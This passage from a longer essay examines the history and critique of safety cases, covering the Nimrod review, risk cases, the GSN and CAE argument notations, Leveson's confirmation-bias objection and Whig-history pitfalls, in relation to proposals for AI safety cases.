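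6. The people who operated and maintained the equipment contributed too little.
7. The cost was out of proportion to the risks.
8. They described ageing aircraft as designed, without considering wear and deterioration.
9. Authors wrote them to comply with a rule, following a mechanical format and tending to give the answer the customer wanted.
10. Auditors checked the process and not the substance.
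11. Authors set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
12. Once finished, they sat on shelves. The Nimrod's was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that show compliance without making anyone safer. He thought it was worse than useless because it gave people a false sense of security.

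The eleventh criticism is the most fundamental, since it would apply even to a short, clear safety case written in-house by experts. It is similar to Leveson's warning about confirmation bias. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had reached their conclusion before they began, so they had little reason to check whether the bay contained fire-fighting equipment.

The fourth and eighth items on the list both stem from writing a safety case too late, though the list does not include lateness as a separate item. Haddon-Cave recommended an article on the subject by Tim Kelly, the safety specialist whose later work Buhl and colleagues use as the basis of their method. In *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), Kelly described the "apologetic safety case", which is started after the design is final. If its writers find a serious flaw, they make an excuse for it to avoid an expensive redesign.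 The Nimrod was an extreme example, because its safety case came more than 30 years after its design.

Haddon-Cave agreed with Kelly and his colleague John McDermid about how to write a safety case for an old system. They advised looking for the hazards the system presents now and identifying inadequate controls, rather than trying to reconstruct the safety case that someone should have written when the system was new.

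Railway safety cases had already drawn some of these complaints. In his Ladbroke Grove inquiry, Lord Cullen wrote that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. A senior railway inspector told him that using consultants to write them was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

This agreement makes the twelve criticisms more credible, as do the later complaints by Thompson and Taylor about offshore safety cases, but neither shows how common the faults were. Haddon-Cave was investigating the loss of one aircraft, and people who give evidence to accident inquiries have usually seen the system at its worst.

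### What Haddon-Cave wanted instead

Haddon-Cave's first recommendation on safety cases was that the ministry should keep them, provided it brought the work in-house and slimmed it down. Each type of aircraft or other platform would have a single concise document covering its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. Front-line operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing the document.

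Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to emphasise that their purpose was "managing risk, not assuming safety". They would follow six principles with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

Someone writing a safety case for the Nimrod who starts from the claim "this aircraft is safe" will look for support and soon find 30 years of successful flying. If they start instead by asking "how could fuel touch a pipe at 400 degrees?", they have to list every source of fuel and every barrier between it and the pipe, then check that the barriers exist.

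But changing the starting point might not have saved XV230. The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard. It failed because nobody assessed that hazard properly, which could also happen in a document called a risk case. The proposals to involve aircrew and shorten the paperwork deal more directly with what went wrong.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator own the risk case and that either the regulator or the armed services write it, but a regulator that wrote the risk case could not judge it independently.

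Haddon-Cave, by then a High Court judge, returned to the subject eight years later in a speech to a nuclear industry conference in Birmingham, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He called safety cases "invaluable" and "here to stay", but said that in some fields they had become part of the problem, a "comfort blanket" against facing real risks.

He also warned his audience about Goal Structuring Notation. A diagram in this notation has the goal to be proved at the top, so it can encourage people to work backwards from the answer. He had seen some that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave readers false comfort.

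### The new regulator and its rules

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations on 16 December 2009. In a statement that day, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's plans, including its "new approach to Safety Cases".

The largest change was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which began work on 1 April 2010. It published new rules in July 2011, and the armed services appointed named duty holders personally responsible for risks to life. The authority is separate from the people who buy and fly military aircraft but is part of the ministry, and its head reported to the ministry's top civil servant.

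*MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, by the MAA External Audit Panel, reviewed the early results. Duty holders told the panel that the new rules were shorter and easier to find, but had created a "bow wave" of work when they arrived. The MAA had never been fully staffed.

In its manual, the Military Aviation Authority admits that "all too often" safety cases were still stores of evidence with no argument to connect it. It commissioned research on the problem and used the findings, which were reported in October 2016, in its rules on safety cases (Regulatory Article 1205).

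Under these rules, the senior officer responsible for operating an aircraft owns its safety case, except during development, when the official in charge of the programme owns it. The authority kept the regulator's role separate so that no one body both prepares the argument and accepts it, which avoids the weakness in Haddon-Cave's proposal. The authority also refuses to supply a template, because people could fill one in without thinking.

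The manual includes a short history, similar to the standard account, in which industry moves from prescription to safety cases after the Health and Safety at Work Act, in line with the principles of Cullen's Piper Alpha report. A footnote adds that the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 had already introduced a licensing regime that required safety cases, although the phrase "safety case" does not appear in the Act as passed. Readers in other fields can therefore pick up the standard account from official safety guidance.

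### What became of the risk case

The name "risk case" did not last. Feakins and colleagues write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the Ministry of Defence was among the authorities that reviewed and rejected risk cases. They give no date or reason in that passage, but the ministry's later documents fit their account. Its current policy uses "safety cases" in its title, *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024), and the aviation manual defines a safety case in almost the same words as Defence Standard 00-56.

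The aviation manual also departs from the idea behind the name. Kelly and McDermid had advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". But the Military Aviation Authority expects the main claim to be that an aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely.

Much of the substance survived, however. The manual recommends five basic questions, the second of which is "What could go wrong?" It also reprints Haddon-Cave's twelve criticisms and summarises Kelly's article. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors an appendix on the Nimrod Review's findings. Both regulators seem to have decided they could use the criticisms without the new name.

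The Ministry of Defence still describes the Review as central to its approach to safety. On the 20th anniversary of the crash, its director of engineering for armaments said that today's "significant resource challenges" must not distract from safety, according to the ministry's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*. Haddon-Cave had concluded that this kind of distraction weakened the ministry's attention to safety before the accident.

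### The risk case in AI papers

The term "risk case" reappeared in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues published recommendations for companies and regulators. They recommended reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". Feakins and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of research on AI risks, cites this recommendation.

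Clymer and colleagues do not mention Nimrod or Haddon-Cave in their introduction, their executive summary or the one-sentence version of the recommendation. However, they cite a review by Sujan and colleagues, which reports Haddon-Cave's criticism that poor safety cases had contributed to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" approach.

Haddon-Cave wanted one document for each platform, the risk case. Clymer and colleagues want to pair the risk case with a second document, and their comparison with a trial suggests that one would argue for the AI system and the other against it. In a wider criticism of how AI researchers use the safety literature, Feakins and colleagues also point out that Haddon-Cave did not propose this pairing.

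They also treat the ministry's rejection of risk cases as a reason for caution. This objection is weaker, because the ministry's decision not to replace one document with another is little evidence about whether a second team should write an opposing argument.

The Nimrod crash offers some support for that idea. Kelly warned that safety cases fail when the people writing them are skilled but nobody has the skill to challenge them. The Military Aviation Authority compares a safety case to a defence lawyer's argument, which has to survive cross-examination. A team whose job was to show how XV230 could catch fire would have had good reason to ask about H73.

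A second document would also add to the paperwork, which Haddon-Cave wanted to cut. The Nimrod project already had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose staff could have challenged BAE Systems at the handover meetings but had not read its reports. An opposing team for an AI system would need access to the developer's evidence, enough time to study it and a reason to object.

Another recommendation by Clymer and colleagues is closer to Haddon-Cave's thinking, although they do not attribute it to him. They want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to revoke the system's certification if new evidence invalidates it. That would help address his twelfth criticism, provided the auditors examine the system as well as the document.

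## The legal regime and the argument diagram, two things called a safety case

The diagrams that Haddon-Cave criticised are newer than Britain's safety case regimes. HSE had accepted a safety case for every existing offshore installation by the end of November 1995. Tim Kelly described Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the best-known way of drawing a safety argument, in his 1998 doctoral thesis.

The legal regimes grew out of licensing, inspection and public inquiries, while the argument diagrams came from philosophy and software engineering. Both are called "safety cases", so writers easily merge their histories. Buhl and colleagues, for example, take their method from Kelly but recount the history of regulated industries such as energy and petrochemicals.

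### From Toulmin to the safety argument

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published a model of how people justify claims in fields such as law and science. In his model, evidence supports a claim only through a "warrant", a reason for thinking that this kind of evidence bears on this kind of claim. Suppose the claim is that a valve is reliable, and the evidence is that it passed twelve tests. The warrant is that a valve's performance in tests predicts its performance in an emergency, which someone could reject even if they accepted the test results.

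In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more heavily on computers, including in the system that shuts the reactor down. Nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program, so test results alone could not show whether the software was safe. Nuclear engineers therefore decided that a safety case should include an argument explaining how its evidence showed that the safety goals were met.

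In *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010), Bloomfield and Bishop trace their approach to the public inquiry into that reactor, Sizewell B. They worked at Adelard, a London consultancy, and developed the approach through European and British nuclear research. It became Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which Adelard published in a 1998 manual. They describe CAE as similar to Toulmin's model, though "developed somewhat independently". Research at the University of York in the same decade led to Kelly's GSN.

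In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid of the York group wrote that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument in them. They were promoting an alternative, but their complaint is still useful evidence that safety cases were then mostly prose.

The definition of a safety case that AI papers borrow from the Ministry of Defence comes from this line of work. Bloomfield and Bishop say that Adelard drafted the safety case requirements in the ministry's standards. The wording supports this, since Adelard's manual required a convincing argument that a system is adequately safe "for a given application in a given environment", and Defence Standard 00-56 later used the same phrase. An AI paper that quotes the ministry is therefore using a definition from software specialists, not from Lord Cullen's inquiry.

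### The parts of each notation

CAE has three main parts. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is the information that supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is good enough. A large claim usually rests on smaller ones, so the structure looks like a tree with the main claim at the top.

GSN divides the same material more finely. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) lists GSN's six main elements and calls it the most widely adopted notation.

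| GSN element | What it contains | Nearest part of CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A statement the authors want to establish | Claim |
| Strategy | How they divide a goal into smaller goals | Argument |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Evidence |
| Context | The setting, or the meaning of a term | Accompanying text |
| Assumption | Something they accept without proving it | Accompanying text |
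| Justification | Why a goal or strategy is a reasonable choice | Argument or accompanying text |

The last column reflects a disagreement about what belongs in a diagram. Bloomfield and Bishop think context and assumptions are often too complicated for boxes, so they prefer to explain them in prose. GSN gives context and assumptions their own symbols, which makes them harder to overlook but can crowd the diagram.

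Toulmin's model also included rebuttals, the circumstances in which a conclusion would not hold. None of GSN's six main elements represents rebuttals, although researchers have since proposed ways to show opposing arguments.

An explicit argument doesn't need a diagram. Heavner and Holloway (2017), writing for NASA, point out that some people find the graphical notations hard to read. They offer two alternatives, one laid out like a monograph and the other as a table.

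### One gas leak in both forms

The two forms differ in how they would handle the first section's example of a gas compressor with a pipe joint that might leak. An offshore safety case would deal with the leak in several places.

| Part of the safety case | What it might contain about the leak |
|---|---|
| Description of the platform | The compressor's pressure and its distance from the living quarters |
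| Management system | Who may authorise work on the joint, and how permits work |
| Hazard assessment | How often the joint might leak, and who could be hurt |
| Safety-critical elements | A standard that the shutdown valves close within 30 seconds of an alarm |
| Verification | How an independent verifier examines the valves |
| Emergency response | Where people shelter and how they leave |
| Workforce participation | How workers helped to prepare the safety case |

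A claim tree for the same leak might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Claim 1.** A leak at the joint will not kill anyone in the living quarters.
  - **Argument.** If the gas stops quickly, any fire or explosion will be too small to break through the blast wall.
  - **Assumption.** No other pipeline feeds the fire.
  - **Claim 2.** The gas supply stops within 45 seconds.
    - **Claim 3.** Detectors raise the alarm within 15 seconds. *Evidence: trials with test gas.*
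    - **Claim 4.** The valves close within 30 seconds of the alarm. *Evidence: twelve timed tests, the slowest taking 27 seconds.*
  - **Claim 5.** The blast wall can withstand the effects of the gas released in 45 seconds. *Evidence: an explosion calculation and an inspection of the wall.*

The tree shows why 30 seconds matters. If corrosion slows the valves to 60 seconds, claims 2 and 4 are false and the calculation behind claim 5 no longer applies. In the offshore document, the valve standard and the explosion calculation may be hundreds of pages apart, and a reader has to connect them. The tree also shows the assumption about other pipelines, which was false on Piper Alpha.

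But the tree leaves out most of what the operator has to do. It doesn't show who tests the valves, when the next test is due or where the crew should shelter. It also has no legal force of its own, unlike an accepted offshore safety case.

The two forms are compatible, because an operator could put the argument tree inside the hazard assessment. The regulator could then enforce the operator's promises, and its staff could use the tree to help decide whether those promises were enough.

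### How far real safety cases use diagrams

The first offshore and railway safety cases drew little on either notation, because the offshore regulations date from 1992 and the railway regulations from 1994, while Adelard's manual and Kelly's thesis both date from 1998. The offshore regulations do not include an argument diagram in their list of what a safety case must contain. Safety cases are usually confidential, so it is hard to establish how many operators have since added a diagram.

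The railway industry uses "safety case" for two different documents. Britain stopped requiring safety cases from train operators in 2006. But *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that a European standard, EN 50129, makes a safety case part of developing railway systems. A supplier of railway electronics could therefore keep writing safety cases after its customers had stopped.

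The legal and engineering traditions first met in defence. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, the 1997 revision of Defence Standard 00-55 was the first standard to require a safety case specifically for software. By 2010 GSN was the dominant approach in British defence, but Bloomfield and Bishop thought the reasoning in practice was "very informal" and seldom explicit, so a diagram of claims did not guarantee an argument connecting them.

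The nuclear regulator, ONR, has adopted the ideas behind CAE without requiring the notation. It tells its inspectors that some operators set out their claims, arguments and evidence explicitly, and that this can expose gaps or help plan evidence that does not exist yet. ONR considers the approach better suited to engineering systems than to complex safety analysis. It also reports that operators who let software tools drive their move to this approach found it "unproductive", because they had not understood the underlying ideas. It warns that a detailed structure can give "an illusion of proficiency and rigour".

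Specialists may use the notations more than the wider industry does. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed people who had worked on real assurance cases, which apply the same method to security and other properties as well as safety. Seventeen of them (89%) had used a structured notation. An earlier survey had found that practitioners preferred text and rarely used diagrams. Practice could have changed between the two studies, or the researchers could have reached different kinds of engineers.

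### Studies of structured arguments

NASA paid for two of the main studies. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) describes twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields. Such examples show how people use a method, but finding out whether it makes systems safer would require a comparison with similar projects that used something else.

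The same researchers then asked directly whether assurance cases succeed. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) relied on published literature and interviews. Habli and colleagues point out that the literature contained very little systematic research and that the interviewees were reporting their own experience. Buhl and colleagues cite the 2017 study for their statement that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

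Habli and colleagues list seven claims about assurance cases from the 2017 study, including that they organise information better than conventional methods, allocate responsibility more clearly and offer an efficient route to certification. The list does not include a claim that assurance cases reduce accidents. It does include the claim that they are "successful where suitable", which is hard to disprove because any failure could be counted as an unsuitable use.

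Habli and colleagues call the overall evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They work at York, where GSN began, so they had little reason to understate that evidence. They don't conclude that safety cases are useless, but they ask whether and how writing one does more good than other safety work a company could do with the same money and time.

They want researchers to test rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour. Writing an argument may make engineers understand their system better, in which case they should discover problems while drafting and change the design. Or it may divert them into polishing the document, which would improve while the design stayed the same. Watching engineers at work could help distinguish between these explanations without waiting decades for accident records.

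Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. According to Rushby (2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed methods and found that they could give implausible results.

A simple example shows one difficulty. Suppose safety depends on ten claims, and the authors are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is:

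0.95^10 ≈ 60%

Now suppose all the doubts have a single cause, such as a possible fault in the instrument behind every test. If the instrument works, all ten claims are true, and if it doesn't, they all fail, so the chance that all ten are true is 95%. A diagram with ten boxes could look the same in both situations, so someone has to find out how the doubts are related before calculating that chance.

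More recently, *LLMs as Judges* (2025) used language models to review GSN safety cases, after converting the diagrams into structured prose. Its criteria include whether an argument is circular and whether a reviewer can find grounds for rejecting it. Good results would show that a model can judge a document, which is useful, but they would not be evidence that the system described in the document is safer.

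Other projects use language models to write the arguments. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) reports that detecting bias in automated evaluation has received little attention. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases might work mainly by making engineers think hard about their system. If so, a safety case that a model drafts in minutes may do much less good.

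### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer whose work Buhl and colleagues cite, made the best-known argument against safety cases in 2011. Her central objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Reviewers have the same tendency, so their review may not correct the bias.

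Leveson used "safety case" in that paper to mean an argument for why a system is safe, and "assurance case" as the more general term. But she was also arguing against a legal regime. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, many people wanted the United States to adopt Britain's offshore system. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, summarised four objections:

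- Confirmation bias leads to incorrect safety cases.
- Regulators can't be experts in every kind of argument a company might make.
- The regime needs more staff than many governments can provide.
- Nobody has shown that it works better than prescriptive regulation.

Only the objection about bias is mainly about arguments. The two about regulators concern the legal regime. She reports that Norway had about 100 people auditing and inspecting 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or nearly 60 installations each. That ratio is a serious obstacle to copying the regime, but it has no bearing on whether GSN is a good notation.

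Her evidence that bias produces bad safety cases is weaker. She wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, but few safety cases are public, and those may not be typical. She also gave no error rate for other methods, so her experience does not show that arguments are worse than the alternatives.

Leveson and other members of the mailing list disagreed about whether rules avoid confirmation bias. She held that following a required process is not subject to it. An engineer agreed with her about the bias but thought it was "prevalent in all regulatory frameworks". Leveson is right that an inspector can check whether a test was carried out without having to judge an argument. But the people who wrote the rule had to decide that the test was enough, and they could have been biased too. A rule does have the advantage that many people examine and use it over the years,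 whereas a safety case for one system may have only a few readers.

White, who had written several safety cases, accepted in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that safety case writers set out to argue for safety, but questioned whether this alone amounts to bias. White also quoted another member's point that there are many notions of a safety case, and that the objection may succeed against only some of them.

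Leveson's history combines two of those notions. In the 2014 discussion, she wrote that she believed safety cases came into being only after Piper Alpha. Wilkinson, the former offshore regulator, noticed that her 2011 paper traces the term to Cullen's report but refers on the next page to a safety case requirement under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. None of the AI passages makes the standard account's claim about the origin of safety cases, but it appears in the work of Leveson, the specialist Buhl and colleagues rely on for their history.

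### Kelly's worries from inside the field

Supporters of safety cases had already raised similar concerns. Kelly warned in 2008 about reviewers who lack the skill to challenge a safety case, which is much the same as Leveson's point about regulators' expertise. He treated the problem as a fault to correct, while she treats it as a reason to reject the regime. Kelly, who invented GSN and had no obvious motive to exaggerate its dangers, also warned that elaborate diagrams can make both their authors and their readers overconfident.

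Later specialists have largely accepted the criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares Leveson's objections with Haddon-Cave's and finds that they overlap. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists bias among four main criticisms, along with poor guidance on writing arguments, dependence on the regulator and the difficulty of expressing uncertainty. A better notation might help with the guidance and the uncertainty, but it can't increase the number of inspectors a regulator has.

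### The deliberate search for doubts

Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a capable regulator. He says the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasise rigorous challenge for this reason. His answer depends on having enough good inspectors, which Leveson doubts most governments can achieve.

Bloomfield and Bishop had described two other safeguards in 2010, the year before Leveson's paper. One is independent assessment, to counter what they call "blinkered views". The other is to combine the argument from claims with an analysis that starts from the system's known weaknesses, to determine whether each could cause harm.

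Bloomfield later developed this idea with John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias a "natural concern", since safety case writers are arguing in the system's favour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider outside review a good defence, but they note that it usually comes late. They therefore want safety case writers to look for "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt the argument, from the beginning, and to record each doubt and its resolution in the safety case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards.

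*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which one of the shutdown valves took 50 seconds to close. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, the engineers might have run all twelve tests at low pressure, which would make the results weak evidence about a leak at full pressure.

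The method also uses counterclaims, which state the opposite of a claim, and countercases, which are complete arguments that the system is unsafe. To assess the strength of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "confirmation measures". A simple one compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if a counterclaim were true.

Suppose the claim is that a valve closes too slowly 1% of the time, and the counterclaim is that it does so 10% of the time. The chances of twelve successful tests in a row are:

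- If the claim is true: 0.99^12 ≈ 89%
- If the counterclaim is true: 0.90^12 ≈ 28%

A good valve would probably pass all twelve tests, but a valve ten times worse would also pass them more than a quarter of the time. The twelve successes are therefore only about three times as likely if the claim is true as if the valve is ten times worse. Someone who looked only for support might have stopped at twelve, but the engineers would need 32 successes in a row to raise that ratio to 20.

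This answers part of Leveson's objection well, because it gives authors a definite task that works against their bias. But those same authors may choose weak doubts and dismiss them too easily. A separate team arguing the opposite side would be a stronger safeguard.

The method also needs testing by people who did not design it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how authors write Assurance 2.0 cases with a software tool from Adelard, so the consultancy has a commercial interest in the method's success. A useful trial would give reviewers safety cases with known flaws and measure whether those who searched for defeaters found more of the flaws.

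### Why evidence about one is not evidence about the other

The regime and the notation can occur separately or together, as these examples show.

| | Mostly prose or detailed rules | Structured notation |
|---|---|---|
| An outside regulator requires a safety case | The first offshore safety cases, 1993–95 | Nuclear operators that have adopted CAE |
| No outside regulator requires one | Civil airliners, which Leveson describes as under prescriptive rules | British defence equipment with a GSN argument |

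To find out whether a notation helps, researchers would need to compare similar projects that fall under the same legal regime but differ in notation. Testing the effect of a regime would require similar projects that use the same notation under different regimes. Comparing the first offshore safety cases with GSN arguments in defence would not isolate either effect, because the regime, the notation and the industry all differ.

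Suppose researchers proved that the offshore regime had halved the number of major gas leaks. That reduction would have come from a system of inspectors, legal penalties and documents written mostly in prose. An AI company that drew a GSN diagram for its own use would have no such inspectors or penalties, so the result would give it little reason to expect a similar benefit. Similarly, an experiment showing that GSN helped reviewers find more errors would not show that a government should make safety cases compulsory. The Nimrod's defective safety case counts against how the ministry and its contractors worked, but it did not test the offshore regime.

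Evidence about the legal regime can apply to the argument diagram if it identifies something the two have in common. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. If that examination produced the benefit, a good claim tree might encourage the same kind of examination. But a claim tree would not be enough if the companies made the effort only because a regulator could shut their platforms down.

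## Whig history and the usable past in arguments from older technologies

A short history can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the writer has to choose where to begin and what to leave out. Historians have two terms for histories that make these choices to suit the present. Whig history presents the past as progress towards whatever the writer approves of now, and a usable past is one that someone selects to meet a present need.

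The idea of Whig history comes from *The Whig Interpretation of History* (Butterfield, 1931), a book on English political and religious history. The idea of a usable past comes from a 1918 essay on American literature by the critic Van Wyck Brooks. Neither man was writing about regulation, so applying either idea to safety cases is a stretch.

### Butterfield's objection

The Whigs were an English party that championed Parliament against the Crown. Herbert Butterfield criticized historians who sided with Whigs and Protestants and sorted people in the past into those who helped progress and those who obstructed it. Such a historian could draw a line from Martin Luther through generations of Whigs to modern liberty. Butterfield called this line a "mental trick". He feared that historians would forget they had drawn it and mistake it for a chain of causes.

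He thinks the problem starts with the question a historian asks. People who look back from the present ask how religious liberty arose, and soon ask whom to thank for it. A historian immersed in the sixteenth century is more likely to ask why people then persecuted each other so readily.

The history of offshore safety changes in the same way. Someone who admires goal-based regulation asks who introduced it, and the obvious answer is Lord Cullen. A historian of the 1970s would ask why officials spent most of that decade writing detailed rules, which they did in response to the loss of the Sea Gem drilling rig. The people who wrote those rules saw them as the reform, though after Piper Alpha they looked like the old system that had failed.

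Butterfield also blamed brevity. Writers who shorten a history by keeping only what matters today follow a rule for leaving things out, often without noticing. They may then find a lesson in the story that came from the rule and not from the evidence. Butterfield did not object to assumptions as long as historians knew they were making them.

Herbert Butterfield preferred to see the present as the result of a clash between parties, and often a result that neither wanted. The offshore regime fits this description well, since neither the unions nor the oil companies got everything they asked for.

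William Cronon, writing as president of the American Historical Association (2012), repeats a famous joke that Butterfield's book attacked Whig historians for some 130 pages without naming one. Cronon also finds that Butterfield stretched the word "whig" to cover almost any story in which something improves. By that definition, an accurate account of falling death rates would be whig history, so calling a story whig history doesn't refute it.

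Butterfield may not have meant to reject progress. Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling ‘das Herbert Butterfieldproblem’*, argues that he objected only to histories that credit progress to one party, and that he believed progress came from opponents having to deal with each other. Other scholars read Butterfield's book as an attack on every story of progress, but its passage about clashing parties supports Haughton's reading.

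### Brooks and the past as a storehouse

Brooks thought American writers had no living tradition to build on. Brandom (2024) explains in *Usable pasts* that Brooks blamed the professors, whose histories of literature honoured what commercial America already approved of and treated recent writing as a failure. Brooks wanted Americans to create a past that would help new writers, as Thomas Carlyle and Jules Michelet had done in Europe. He also noticed that the Italians and the British understood French history differently because they needed different things from it.

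The practice was older than Brooks's phrase. According to Leuchtenburg, the historians James Harvey Robinson and Charles Beard boasted in 1907 that they had "consistently subordinated the past to the present". *An Unusable Past?* (U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2013) describes how later scholars of many political views, especially radical historians of the United States, took up the phrase. Some on the left refused to write history this way. In *Jesse Lemisch says he is not and never has been a believer*, Lemisch recalls disagreeing in the 1960s with the idea that left-wing historians had a duty to "serve the movement".

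Brooks recommended selection, and he also wrote, in a passage quoted in RealClearBooks' *The Use and Abuse of History* (2022), that "the spiritual past has no objective reality" and yields only what we can look for in it. That is a defensible view of a literary tradition, since a young novelist can adopt Herman Melville as an ancestor without making a causal claim. But an official who adopts the offshore regime as a model is predicting that similar laws will have similar effects, and the prediction can be wrong. Brands, in *A usable past*, asks whether such a past can be useful if it isn't true. An untrue past can be useful for regulation, but only by luck.

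A usable past can include failures. Brooks wanted to study how talented American writers had gone wrong so that their successors would recognise the same obstacles. A policy writer following his example would study the failed petroleum code of the 1960s as closely as the regime that eventually replaced it.

### In defence of selection

Cronon gives "two cheers" for whig history because historians can't write anything without abridging, and readers reasonably want to know how the present came about. He asks historians to abridge without turning people into heroes and villains, and to keep enough twists in the story to show that the outcome wasn't inevitable.

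Armitage (2023), in *In Defense of Presentism*, points out that historians use "presentism" as an insult for at least five things. One is Whig history. Another is letting present concerns influence which questions to ask, which he thinks no historian can plausibly deny doing. He is more wary of interpreting the past in categories that people at the time would not have recognised.

Studying old safety law because of frontier AI is an unavoidable kind of presentism. Dating the safety case to 1965 is riskier, because it applies a later category to that year's Act. The modern term can still help historians notice similar documents with other names, such as the nuclear safety reports of the 1970s. Armitage similarly allows historians of the plague to use modern genetics, which nobody at the time could have understood.

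Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help busy decision-makers use history better, drawing on many case studies from American government. Honest History's *Neustadt, Richard E & Ernest R May* highlights their insistence on recognising how the present differs from the past. They valued the past as a guide to the future, but wanted people to keep comparing past, present and future.

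Boeing's argument for part of its 737 MAX-8 airliner shows the risk of neglecting differences between an older system and a new one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

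Cullen handled an analogy much better. He borrowed the safety report from chemical plants but changed it because people also live on oil platforms.

### One British record with three beginnings

The lesson drawn from a precedent also depends on where its story begins. An account of the British record can start in 1957, 1972 or 1988, and each version below is accurate but incomplete.

One version of the history starts with the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Less than two years later, while the first commercial nuclear power stations are still under construction, Parliament requires their operators to hold licences, so inspectors are in place before most of the industry exists. The lesson in this version is that a dangerous technology should be licensed early in its development.

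If the story begins in 1972, its lesson is that a government can plan reform in advance, without a disaster to prompt it. In this version, Lord Robens and his committee spend two years reviewing safety law, decide there is too much of it and recommend broad duties supported by flexible codes. Parliament enacts much of this in 1974, and ten years later the largest chemical plants have to justify their safety in writing.

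The story of Piper Alpha begins in 1988, when 167 people die on an oil platform where inspectors had noticed few problems. A judge investigates, the government accepts all his recommendations, and within five years the law requires safety cases offshore. The story's lesson is that serious reform follows a disaster, so reformers should have their proposals ready.

Each version depends on leaving something out.

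| Start | Omitted fact | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Ministers were considering controls in 1956, and the 1959 Act exempted the body whose reactor had burned | The fire was not the only cause, and the law did not cover the operator that had the accident |
| 1972 | The Flixborough explosion of 1974 killed 28 people and created the political will to control major hazards | Planning produced the general duties, but accidents did much to produce the safety report |
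| 1988 | Large chemical plants had been subject to a safety report requirement since 1984 | Cullen extended an existing idea to an industry that had escaped it |

A fourth starting date, the loss of the Sea Gem in 1965, almost reverses the standard account. A history that ran from that loss to the detailed rules that followed would suggest that governments learn from disasters to be more prescriptive.

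Where the story ends also affects how successful safety cases seem. A history can end well by stopping in November 1995, when every existing offshore installation had an accepted safety case, but it then leaves out the neglected equipment that inspectors had found by 2007 during KP3.

The right starting date depends on what is being explained. The year 1988 is a sensible starting point for explaining why offshore law changed in the 1990s, but it is at least four years too late for explaining where the safety case came from. One way to test a lesson is to start at the previous accident or law and check whether the lesson still holds. The advice to look for major hazards systematically does, because the experts who met after Flixborough had already reached the same conclusion. The claim that goals replaced rules holds up much less well, because the rules had themselves replaced something looser.

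### How the story gets shorter

The choice of starting date is one of several ways a history loses detail. For example, the statement that Britain replaced prescriptive rules with safety cases after Piper Alpha is roughly true, but it leaves out the general safety duty that already applied offshore and the years it took to replace the old rules.

Precedents are usually regimes that still exist, because a writer can easily read the current law and talk to the current regulator, while arrangements that a government abandoned are harder to find. A list of only existing regimes would omit two instructive British failures, the early petroleum code and Railtrack's review of its own customers' safety cases.

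Regulators also tell their own histories, often beginning with a disaster, as British nuclear inspectors do with Windscale. These stories help in training because they remind staff why the work matters. But a regulator has less reason to research what its predecessor did well, or whether the law would have changed without the disaster.

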